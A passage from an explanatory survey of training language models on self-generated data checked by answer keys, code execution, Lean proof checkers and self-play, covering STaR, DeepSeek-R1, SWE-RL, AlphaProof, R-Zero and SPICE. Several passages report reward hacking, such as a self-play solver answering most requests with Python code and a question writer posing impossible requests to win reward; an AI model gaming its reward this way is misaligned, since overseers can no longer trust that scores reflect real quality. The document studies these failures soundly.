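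A rubric works best when the model can check each criterion using only the text of the answer. Suppose a rubric for medical advice requires the answer to mention two side effects and give the correct dose. The model can count the side effects in the text, but to check the dose, it must already know the right figure or look it up. If the model also writes the rubric, the rubric may contain the same wrong dose as the answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues warn more generally that correlated errors become a greater risk as feedback relies less on independent evidence.

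Constitutional AI worked for tone and harmful content partly because the judge could compare the reply with a principle stated in the prompt. Self-rewarding training didn't improve scores on factual questions, partly because the judge often needed facts that were in neither the prompt nor the reply.

Still, a model can sometimes recognise a fact that it can't recall. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models generally learned to accept the right answer and reject a wrong one before they could produce the answer themselves. With too little training on a fact, they could do neither, and with enough training, most could do both. Self-judgement on facts is therefore most promising when a model has had enough training to recognise a fact but not enough to recall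 it.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in commercial models. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When they proposed scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and 12% of the incorrect ones. If those rates applied to its own answers, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to about 87%. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the researchers supplied the incorrect scores, whereas the model would already find its own wrong answers plausible. This difference may also help explain why Song and colleagues found almost no benefit on Natural Questions, where models judged their own answers, though those models were also older.

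After further training to update a fact, the open models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct alongside the new one. A self-check could therefore let outdated answers through if the training data included text from an earlier version of the model.

Letting GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models reason for longer made no meaningful difference to their overall accuracy in checking facts, although long reasoning had helped the judges in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A model can redo a calculation, but it can't work out an arbitrary basketball score that it never learned. Adding a second model helps only partly, because their errors overlap. Even on stock-market prices, where GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each more than 90% accurate, they were wrong on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict.

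## Answer keys, code execution and proof checkers

A model that consistently calculates 17 × 24 as 398 will probably miss the mistake when it checks its own work. An answer key, a test program or a proof checker can catch it because none of them relies on the model's arithmetic. But each one tests only part of what makes an answer good.

| Check | What goes in | What acceptance guarantees | What stays unchecked |
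|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The model's final answer and a stored answer | The two answers match | The reasoning, and whether the stored answer is right |
| Code execution | A program and a set of tests | The program passed those tests | Other inputs, and whether the tests ask for the right thing |
| Proof checker | A formal statement and a formal proof | The proof establishes the statement | Whether the statement matches the intended problem |

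### Answer keys

Questions with known answers are plentiful, but few come with the reasoning that leads to the answer. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write the missing reasoning and kept only the reasoning that reached the known answer. Much of the later training with answer keys uses a version of this method.

The researchers started with GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, and CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. The prompt contained ten questions with worked reasoning, and the model wrote reasoning and an answer for each of 9,741 training questions. A program kept the attempts whose answer matched the key. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on those attempts, used the new version to generate the next batch of attempts, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. Each round of fine-tuning started from the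 original GPT-J to avoid overfitting.

This loop stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because failed attempts add nothing to the training data. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave the model the correct answer to each failed question as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then deleted the hint and trained the model as if it had found the answer unaided. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-J answered correctly on CommonsenseQA and on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K:

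| Training | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None, with worked examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the answers alone | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR's best version nearly matched the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. Fine-tuning on the answers alone used the same answer key, so STaR's advantage over it probably comes from the reasoning. But the STaR experiments didn't include a model trained on unfiltered reasoning, so these scores don't show how much the check contributed. Amin and colleagues later made that comparison on GSM8K with Gemma 2. Training on unfiltered answers lowered the score by 6.6 points, while training on only the correct ones raised it by 15.2.

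The outside information in this loop is the stored answer, which a person wrote or approved in most datasets. The filter can't check reasoning on a question that has no stored answer, and if the stored answer is wrong, the filter selects reasoning that leads to the mistake.

A model can also reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. In the pencil problem, it might calculate 17 × 24 as 418 and then 418 − 9 as 399. Both steps are wrong by ten, but the errors cancel and the answer passes the check. This is rare in arithmetic but common in multiple-choice questions, where guessing among five options gives the right answer 20% of the time.

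By the odds rule for filtering, the share of accepted attempts that are sound depends on how often unsound reasoning reaches the right answer. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and all of those reach the right answer. If unsound attempts reach it 1% of the time, as might happen in arithmetic, about 98.5% of the accepted attempts are sound. If the unsound attempts are random guesses among five options, the share falls to 77%. With a yes-or-no question, it falls to 57%, because the answer key removes only half of the unsound attempts.

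Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem in some of the model's accepted arguments, which were circular. These arguments claimed that the answer must have a certain property and that the chosen option had it, without explaining why. The researchers also tried sampling with more randomness to get correct answers to more questions, but this produced more right answers with faulty reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless. The researchers considered filtering out bad reasoning an open problem for questions whose answers are easy to guess.

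Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used answer keys for reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. They began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a pretrained model, and trained it with GRPO without first showing it worked solutions. The reward had two parts with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

For mathematics, the accuracy part of the reward came from comparing the model's final answer with the stored one. For competition programming, it came from compiling the code and running it on test cases. The format part required the model to put its reasoning between special tags. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues did not use a trained reward model for these tasks because they had seen reward hacking with such models in large-scale training.

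The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the majority answer from 16 attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. The model also reasoned at much greater length and more often rechecked its steps or tried another approach, although it was not directly rewarded for doing so.

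Guo and colleagues emphasise that the method needs no human-written reasoning. It still needs questions and correct answers, and Yang, Fu and colleagues point out that human influence remains in the target attached to each task. These targets contain little information, though. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so an answer key for such problems holds at most about ten bits per question, however many attempts a program checks against it. The model writes the long solutions, which is why researchers disagree about whether such training teaches new abilities or draws out existing ones.

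The reward also did not depend on readability. R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, since a correct answer earned the same reward in either language. The final model, DeepSeek-R1, therefore went through more stages. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with the rule-based rewards and an extra reward for staying in one language. They then fine-tuned again on a mixture of filtered reasoning and other text, about 800,000 samples according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). A last round of reinforcement learning added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

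Scores from before and after the first reinforcement learning stage show where the rule-based rewards had most effect:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, accuracy | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge and reasoning | 74.1% | 83.8% |
| Codeforces, programming competition rating | 1,534 | 1,687 |
| IF-Eval, following instructions | 71.7% | 72.0% |
| Arena-Hard, open-ended requests with a model as judge | 77.0% | 73.2% |

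Performance improved on problems with definite answers but hardly changed, or got worse, on the two tests of how well the model served users. Part of the AIME gain may be recovered ability, because R1-Zero had already reached 77.9% and the fine-tuning on readable examples had reduced that ability somewhat.

The later reward models improved the model's handling of open-ended requests, and its Arena-Hard score rose to 92.3%. But Guo and colleagues used these reward models for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because more training on their scores could lead to reward hacking. R1-Zero had trained on rule-based rewards for 26 times as long. This difference fits the case for grounded checks, but the two rewards covered different tasks, and the researchers didn't run the same training without a check. Chaudhry's control runs are better evidence of the check's effect, though they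 used a much smaller model.

### Code execution

*Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better* (Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai, 2022) compares checked and unchecked training data for code almost directly. Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, wrote two sets of programming puzzles with solutions, each containing a million puzzles. A Python interpreter had confirmed the solutions in only one set. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, separately on each set and tested it on 228 new puzzles, with 100 attempts at each. GPT-Neo solved 7.5% of the puzzles before fine-tuning, 21.5% after training on the unchecked set, and 38.2% after training on the checked set.

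Checking also removes every puzzle that Codex failed to solve, so the checked puzzles were shorter on average and all of them had a solution. Running the code may therefore have produced some of the 16.7-point difference by selecting better puzzles, rather than by replacing wrong solutions with right ones.

A puzzle in this format is a short function that returns True for a correct answer, and a solution is a second function that produces one. The pencil question could look like this:

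```
def f(n): return n + 9 == 17 * 24
def g(): return 17 * 24 - 9
```

The interpreter runs `f(g())`. `g()` returns 399, and 399 + 9 is 408, so the result is True. A solution that returned 389 would fail. Nobody has to supply the answer 399, because the interpreter does the multiplication, so a model can write both the puzzle and the solution and still get a grounded verdict.

Haluptzok and colleagues used this to let GPT-Neo train on its own work. They put some of 155 existing puzzles, without solutions, in the prompt, and the model continued with new ones. A program removed duplicates, invalid code and puzzles with trivial answers, which eliminated about half of them. The model then made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle. The interpreter gave each attempt one second, and the researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest. The table compares data from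 different writers, all used to fine-tune the same 2.7-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Puzzles solved within 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| One million checked pairs from a GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters | 15.4% |
| One million checked pairs from a GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters | 18.9% |
| One million checked pairs from the model itself | 20.6% |
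| One million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| One million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

The model's accuracy almost tripled with its own checked data, but it did about as well with unchecked data from Codex. Data from a stronger model can evidently make up for a missing check, at least when the model being trained starts far behind. The experiment didn't test the model's own data unchecked, so it doesn't measure how much the interpreter contributed to self-training. The result with the smallest GPT-Neo is indirect evidence that the interpreter helped, since data from a model 20 times smaller is unlikely to add much beyond showing which attempts ran correctly, though the larger model could also have learned the puzzle format from it.

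Most of the gain came from the first round of self-training, which used only 25,000 pairs. The second round used a million and added little. Haluptzok and colleagues stopped there because of the cost.

Running a solution doesn't check whether the puzzle makes sense. In one generated puzzle, a variable named "side" held the perimeter of a triangle, and the code referred to other variables in a confused way. A solution still passed if it made the function return True. Comments in the generated code were sometimes wrong too, and running the code doesn't test them. A solution also only has to work for the puzzle's own input, so a pass doesn't show that it would work on others.

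Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, extended the idea from puzzles to whole software projects. They used an open 32-billion-parameter model from Meta that had not yet gone through its reinforcement learning stage. The model both wrote bugs and repaired them, and learned from both tasks.

In the first role, the model receives a working project and has to find out how to run its tests. It then damages the code and weakens the tests so that they no longer detect all the damage. In a project that manages a shop's stock, for example, the model might delete the function that handles returned goods, along with a test that checks that 17 boxes of 24 pencils, minus nine returned, leave 399 pencils. In the second role, the model sees the damaged project and the deleted test, and has to write code that passes the test.

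A bug enters training only if running the project confirms several things:

- The chosen tests pass on the original code.
- Enough of them fail after the damage.
- Weakening the tests hides some of the failures.
- Each damaged file matters, so that restoring that file alone makes at least one failing test pass.

A repair earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The system restores the original test files before running them, so the model gains nothing by editing the tests. When a repair fails, the broken code can become a new bug for another attempt.

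The reward for writing a bug depends on the share s of repair attempts that succeed. An invalid bug earns −1, and a valid one earns −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Otherwise, a valid bug earns 1 − 1.8s, so a bug repaired in one of eight attempts earns 0.775 and a bug repaired in half of them earns 0.1. Training worked nearly as well when every valid bug earned the same reward, perhaps because a success rate from a few attempts is too noisy to learn from.

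Training on self-generated bugs raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The benchmark issues were written in English, although the training bugs came with tests and no description. Wei and colleagues also trained the same model on human-written issue descriptions and tests for the same projects, and it scored lower throughout training than the model trained on self-generated bugs.

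Both of these runs rewarded code for passing tests, so the comparison favours self-generated tasks over human-written ones but does not measure the value of the check. The method also still depends on human data. The projects already worked, and the test files had to come from them, so programmers had decided what counted as correct before the model introduced any bugs. Wei and colleagues consider this an advantage over Absolute Zero, which uses only a Python interpreter. They argue that someone who could interact only with an interpreter might learn everything about Python but little of what real software contains.

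Some bugs that passed the checks were more useful for training than others. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the model usually made one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and these gave the weakest results. Removing large pieces of code worked better, and combining this with reversing past changes from the project's history worked best. Training only on valid bugs saved from earlier runs worked less well than having the model keep writing new ones. The checks kept out invalid tasks, but training also needed tasks that were difficult and varied.

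### Proof checkers

Tests can cover only some inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. Consider the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, the claim and a proof can look like this:

```
theorem sum_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. They introduce two natural numbers, m and n, and assume that m is twice some number a and n is twice some number b. The claim is that m + n is twice some number c.

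The proof starts after the word `by`. Each line is a tactic, a command that changes what is known or what remains to be shown. The first tactic extracts a number a and the fact that m = 2a from the first assumption. The second does the same for b and n. The last uses a + b as the number c, which leaves the equation m + n = 2(a + b) to prove. A built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, `omega`, proves it from the two known facts.

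Lean then turns the tactics into a complete record of the argument, and a part of Lean called the kernel checks it. If the last line had proposed a + b + 1, the remaining equation would have been false, `omega` would have failed and Lean would have rejected the proof. If Lean accepts the proof, the claim holds for every pair of even numbers, no matter who or what wrote it.

AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, learned to prove theorems by practising in Lean (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A network with three billion parameters reads the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how much work remains. A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and focuses on the promising ones. Each tactic subtracts one point, so a proof with three tactics scores −3 and shorter proofs score higher. If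 a proof splits into two parts that need four and seven more tactics, only the longer part counts.

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs. This training taught it the basics of Lean, but further practice required many more problems than people had formalized. So a version of Gemini, Google's language model, translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements.

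Many translations could be wrong without spoiling the training. A mistranslated problem is still a formal statement, and Lean can check an attempt to prove or disprove it. The training loop runs as follows:

1. A program selects a statement, sets a limit on computation, and randomly assigns the task of proving or disproving it.
2. The network and the search program look for a sequence of tactics that does so.
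3. Lean checks the result, and the attempt ends with a proof, a disproof or a timeout.
4. The network trains on the successful attempts and returns to the remaining statements with better suggestions.

This training used the equivalent of 4,000 of Google's specialised processors running for 20 days. Over that time, the system steadily proved or disproved a larger share of statements and solved more of the competition problems kept out of training. The final version solved about 30% of historical olympiad problems with only 300 search steps per attempt, while early versions couldn't reach that rate even with vastly more steps.

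For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trained further while trying to solve them. It generated many variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and ran the same loop on them. This raised its success rate by another 15 percentage points over 12 processor-hours of search alone, both on historical olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam, a competition for university students.

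At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest of the competition. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Google DeepMind (2024) described the combined result, four of six problems, as silver-medal standard. The computation took days, far longer than human contestants have.

AlphaProof is a strong example of learning from self-generated data with a grounded check, because people supplied no proofs for the 80 million statements. It improved far beyond the version that had only imitated human proofs. Hubert and colleagues' main results don't include a run trained on unchecked proofs, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from Lean's checks and how much from the search and the amount of practice.

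Other provers have since solved nearly all of PutnamBench, a standard test of 672 Putnam problems in Lean. In the January 2026 ranking in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), the best system, Aleph Prover, solved 668. Two well-known open models, Goedel-Prover-V2 and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 86 and 47. By 30 September 2026, according to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several systems reported solving all 672.

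NEAR AI achieved one of these perfect scores with a prover that runs on DeepSeek V4, part of a family of models with public weights. The prover is therefore a leading candidate for the strongest open prover of 2026, though the search program around the model may not be public. The ranking compares whole systems that use very different amounts of computation, so it provides little evidence of how much any of them gained from self-generated proofs.

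### The gap between a problem and its formal statement

Lean checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a small translation error can make a valid proof worthless. Suppose a translator working on the example above left out the 2 and asked for a proof of `∃ c, m + n = c`. This means only that m + n equals some number, which is true of any two numbers, so a one-line proof will pass without showing anything about evenness.

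Translation errors can also turn true claims into false ones. Subtracting b from a and then adding it back gives a, so a translator might write `∀ a b : Nat, a - b + b = a`. But `Nat` stands for the natural numbers, which include no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 there. With a = 3 and b = 5, the left side is 5 rather than 3, so a prover can correctly disprove the formal statement even though the intended claim is true. Worse, if a translation contains contradictory assumptions, every conclusion follows from them, and a prover can "solve" the problem however hard the original was.

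How much a mistranslation matters depends on the use. In AlphaProof's training, a bad translation still gave the network practice in proving things, although too many trivial statements would presumably waste computation. But a user who wants to know whether a particular conjecture holds gets no help from a proof of something else. A mistranslation is also a problem if a developer trains a model on the original English problem paired with the formal result, since the pair would be a false example that had passed the proof check. A faulty statement among AlphaProof's test problems would have made the scores meaningless, and people wrote the formal versions of those problems by hand.

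The same problem arises when the proofs are about software. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) is part of a line of work that uses Lean to prove that programs meet their specifications. Such a proof can rule out failures on inputs that no test covers, but the specification may be incomplete. If it requires a sorting program to return an ordered list but not to keep the original items, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

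Lean can detect some bad translations. It rejects ungrammatical statements, and a disproof of a known theorem or a suspiciously short proof of a hard problem is a sign that the translation is wrong. For a new problem, someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original. If a language model makes the comparison, that part of the check is ungrounded, even though Lean verifies every step of the proof.

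## Questions the model writes for itself

Most training on self-generated answers starts from questions that people wrote. As the model improves, more of these questions become too easy to teach it anything. Several research groups have therefore had the model write the questions too, using one copy or prompt to write them and another to solve them. But a new question has no answer key, so the correct answer has to come from somewhere else.

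### Three sources of answers

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, took the answers from a majority vote. They made two copies of one base model, a question writer and a solver, and trained them in turn:

1. The question writer produces mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The question writer earns the most when half of the answers match the most common one.
2. The updated question writer produces 8,000 questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The researchers keep a question if three to seven of the answers match the most common one.
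3. The solver trains on the kept questions with GRPO, using the most common answer as the key.
4. The updated pair starts the next round.

This check can fail in the same ways as other vote rewards, and the search for hard questions makes it less reliable. When eight or more answers agree, the vote is most likely to be right, but the question is probably too easy to teach much. The filter therefore removes these questions and keeps those on which the solver's answers disagree more.

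Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided the vote by having the model write only questions about code. In one kind of task, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The same model then has to predict that output. In the other two kinds, it has to work out a missing input or a missing program. Training on these tasks also raised average mathematics scores, by 10.9 points for a general model with seven billion parameters and by 15.2 points for a coding model of the same size.

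SPICE covers a wider range of subjects by taking its answers from documents that the solver can't see. The question writer uses a passage of up to 5,992 tokens to produce either a multiple-choice question or one with a short answer, such as a number, formula or name. The solver makes eight attempts, and the model trains on both roles.

Suppose the solver answers the pencil question as before, with two answers of 399, five of 389 and one of 417. R-Zero would keep the question and train the solver towards 389. In Absolute Zero, the question would be a program that calculates 17 × 24 − 9, and Python would return 399. In SPICE, the question writer could copy the right answer if the passage said that the shop kept 399 pencils. If the passage gave only the size of the order and the number of pencils returned, the question writer would have to do the calculation and might also get 389.

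### How the reward sets the difficulty

To discourage questions that the solver always or never gets right, SPICE rewards the question writer according to how much the solver's results vary:

r = exp(−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02)

Here v is the variance of the results, where a correct attempt counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a share p of the attempts succeed, v is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is one half. A question in the wrong format gets −0.1. The table compares this reward with the basic difficulty rewards in the other two systems. For R-Zero, an attempt succeeds if it matches the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

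| Successful attempts | SPICE | R-Zero | Absolute Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Suppose the question writer produces three questions from one passage, with pass rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. The average SPICE reward is 0.52. SPICE subtracts this average from each reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.24, +0.48 and −0.24. Training makes questions like the middle one more likely. Once the solver gets 90% of such questions right, the reward for them falls to 0.28, and the question writer can get a higher reward by asking harder ones.

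Liu and colleagues tested this by freezing either the question writer or the solver at step 200 and pairing it with later versions of the other. The frozen solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as the questions got harder. The pass rate on the frozen writer's questions rose from 55% to 85% with later solvers.

They also compared difficulty rewards using Qwen3-4B. The average test score was 44.9 with SPICE's reward, 43.6 with R-Zero's, and 41.4 with a flat reward for any question that some but not all attempts solved. They report 40.7 for Absolute Zero's reward, but this is doubtful because all 11 test scores are identical to those they give elsewhere for the full Absolute Zero system. The flat reward did relatively worse here than in Wei and colleagues' experiment with software bugs, where it worked nearly as well as a difficulty reward.

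Even with an accurate check, a model that writes questions can learn to write poor practice material. *CS224R Final Report*, a student project at Stanford, used a fixed rule to check answers to Countdown puzzles while a model learned to write the puzzles. The question writer soon mostly wrote puzzles at a single, hard difficulty level. The solver averaged 40.5% accuracy, compared with 59.0% when it trained on the original puzzles. This was one small project, and it gave the question writer only a weak incentive to vary its puzzles.

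### The three systems side by side

Liu and colleagues trained SPICE for 640 iterations on 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical and half about general subjects. They also ran R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same infrastructure, using the publicly available code. Another comparison used a fixed question writer, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, which had access to documents too. The scores are averages over seven mathematics tests and four tests of general reasoning:

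| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B question writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat the next-best method by 1.9 to 3.5 points. But Absolute Zero led R-Zero by at most 1.4 points and fell behind it on OctoThinker-8B, even though running code is a much more reliable check than a vote. This is probably because Absolute Zero trained only on code, while the tests covered other subjects. The systems also differed in their difficulty rewards and the number of attempts per question, so these scores don't isolate the effect of grounding.

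R-Zero's score also depends on who ran the experiment. For Qwen3-4B, Absolute Zero averages 46.4 on the seven mathematics tests in both groups' results, but R-Zero averages 49.9 in Huang and colleagues' results and 45.0 in Liu and colleagues'. SPICE averages 50.6 on these tests, so its lead over R-Zero shrinks from 5.6 points to 0.7 if Huang and colleagues' figure is right. On the three general tests that both groups used, SPICE averages 33.5, and R-Zero averages 31.2 in Huang and colleagues' results. These comparisons are rough, because the two groups also got different scores for the untrained model.

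For OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score equals the highest score among the other methods to the first decimal place on seven of the 11 tests. So many matches are unlikely to be due to chance, and Liu and colleagues don't comment on them. They may come from an error in compiling the table, so the size of SPICE's advantage needs independent confirmation.

### Why self-play might stall

Liu and colleagues propose two reasons why self-play without an outside source stops working. First, factual errors build up because the model trains on its own false answers and then uses what it learned to write more questions. Second, the question writer knows no more than the solver, so it struggles to ask anything new and its questions become simpler and more repetitive. In SPICE, the passage provides a basis for correcting the model's answers and gives the question writer information that the solver doesn't have.

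When Liu and colleagues removed the documents from SPICE, the average score for Qwen3-4B fell from 43.9 to 40.7. Their main table gives 44.9 for the version with documents, so the gap may be slightly larger. Documents seem to help, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations, because removing the documents took away both the source of the answers and the question writer's extra knowledge.

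One way to separate them would be to let the question writer keep the passage but take the answer key from a vote. The question writer would still know more than the solver, but the answers would no longer be grounded. Another would be to let the solver read the passage too, which would remove the difference in knowledge without changing the answer key. *Dr. Zero (2026)* somewhat resembles the second setup because its solver learns to search for information, but it is a different system, not a controlled test.

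The fixed 32-billion-parameter question writer provides some evidence about the second explanation. It was a stronger model and had documents, yet training on its questions gave lower scores than SPICE with every base model. Greater knowledge is evidently not enough, although this question writer couldn't adjust its questions as the solver improved. Liu and colleagues also found that SPICE worked less well when they stopped training its question writer.

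Documents may also help by supplying new topics, which neither explanation covers directly. The 4B model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 on general tests with only mathematical documents, and 44.4 and 37.0 with only general ones. The choice of documents clearly affects what the model learns, but it changes both the subjects the model practises and the facts behind the answers.

*R-Diverse* attributes R-Zero's fading gains to questions that look varied but repeat the same patterns. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many words with others in the same batch. Removing this penalty lowered the 4B model's mathematics average from 49.1 to 45.8, so variety matters. But the penalty can miss repetition when the wording changes. A question about 23 crates of 15 apples, with seven returned, shares few words with the pencil question but needs the same calculation. The penalty also doesn't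 stop the question writer from repeating patterns from earlier batches.

Outside text can make model-written questions more varied even if the answers go unchecked. Yu and colleagues measured this variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds a collection contains. When the models had no examples to work from, GPT-5.5's questions scored 11.1 and DeepSeek-V4's scored 12.0. Prompts that drew on a whole collection of human-written instructions raised the score to 29.1. Some of SPICE's gain could therefore come from the variety of its documents, even if they did not make the answers more accurate.

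*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision (2025)* adds human-written examples to the question writer's prompt in R-Zero's loop, also trains the solver on some human-written tasks, and describes the result as grounded. But the examples in the prompt only influence which questions the writer generates and don't verify the answers to new questions.

### How far documents settle the answers

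SPICE counts a question as valid if a program can read its format, so it has no separate check for misread passages. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the answer keys were right.

The answer keys depend more on the model's own reasoning as the questions get harder. Early in training, the question writer used a passage about the solar system to ask for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. Later, it used the same passage to ask how far an invented planet is from its star. The star is the size of the Sun, and the planet's moon, which is the size of ours and orbits at 374,000 km, exactly covers the star during an eclipse. The key, 149.6 million km, is the distance from Earth to the Sun given in the passage. The question writer had to work out that this distance also fits the invented planet, which the passage doesn't mention. The key was close enough, since the exact answer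 is 149.7 million km, but a mistake in that reasoning would have produced a wrong key.

The difficulty reward can even favour a wrong key. Suppose the passage gives the details of the pencil order but not the final number. With the correct key, 399, two of the eight attempts match and the question writer earns 0.82. With the wrong key, 389, five attempts match and it earns 0.99. A key that no attempt matches earns only 0.04, so the reward discourages many random mistakes. But when the question writer and solver make the same mistake, the question can appear to have almost ideal difficulty.

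Documents can also be wrong. If a web page gives the wrong year for the opening of a bridge, a model that reads it accurately will still write a wrong answer key, and the solver will be rewarded for repeating the error. These errors are less likely to build up than errors in a vote, because the page doesn't change when the model does. Comparing several independent documents could catch some of them, but not mistakes copied from one document to another.

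### Gains without grounded answers

R-Zero improved its solvers substantially without a grounded check. Huang and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 for four rounds and measured their average mathematics scores:

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
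| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. After four rounds all three models still scored well above where they started, though Huang and colleagues describe what followed the first round as a collapse. They also suggest that larger models decline later, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The project page for *R-Zero* reports that an 8B model improved in each of three rounds, from 49.2 to 54.7, but gives no result for a fourth.

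According to Liu and colleagues, the share of correct labels produced by R-Zero's vote fell from 79% to 63% as training continued. VentureBeat, a technology news site, links the decline to harder questions, so the solver didn't necessarily get worse. Most labels were still correct at 63%, which may explain why the models kept much of their early gain. The 4B model averaged 31.2 on general tests with the filter and 26.7 without it, compared with a starting score of 26.3.

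Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, applied self-play to open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. A Llama model with three billion parameters both wrote the questions and answered them. A separate reward model, which is an external but ungrounded check, scored the answers, and the question writer received a higher reward when those scores were low.

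The question writer can earn a high reward by asking for something impossible, whereas in SPICE a question that nobody can answer earns almost no reward. After 1,000 iterations, one request was for a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank. In some early runs with a different reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests with Python code, even when code didn't help. Kuba and colleagues therefore added a quality score to both roles' rewards. A frozen copy of the starting model awarded up to seven points for qualities such as a clear request and a useful answer.

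With GPT-4o as judge, the resulting model beat the original Llama in 40.6% of comparisons, versus 40.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written requests. An unchanged model would win about a third of the time, because the comparison allows ties. Adding self-play after the ordinary training raised the win rate from 40.9% to 43.1%, but without the quality score it fell to 40.0%.

These results are good evidence that a model can improve its responses without human-written requests. They are weaker evidence about factual accuracy, because both the reward model and the final judge were language models. Kuba and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the reward model limits what this method can achieve. They also say that with the quality score, training could continue "effectively, indefinitely", but they report final win rates rather than results over a long run.

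Yu and colleagues found a limit similar to R-Zero's when models repeatedly trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the average mathematics score had risen from 37.1 to 40.3 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 45.3 to 50.6 for the 7B version. Further rounds brought little improvement or made the models worse.

They propose detecting this slowdown by using the model's entropy to track the "information gain" from new questions. If entropy keeps falling on one kind of question, the system would move to less familiar tasks. It would also remove old examples that the model had become confident about.

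Entropy is an unreliable measure of what the model can still learn, because a confident model can be wrong. Entropy can also stay high on questions that teach nothing useful, such as how an unrecorded coin toss landed.

A better measure of a question's value would be how much the model improves after training on it. Zhao and colleagues describe this improvement as the aim of Absolute Zero's reward for question writers, but they estimate it from the solver's current success rate. Measuring it directly would require extra training and a separate set of questions with reliable answers.

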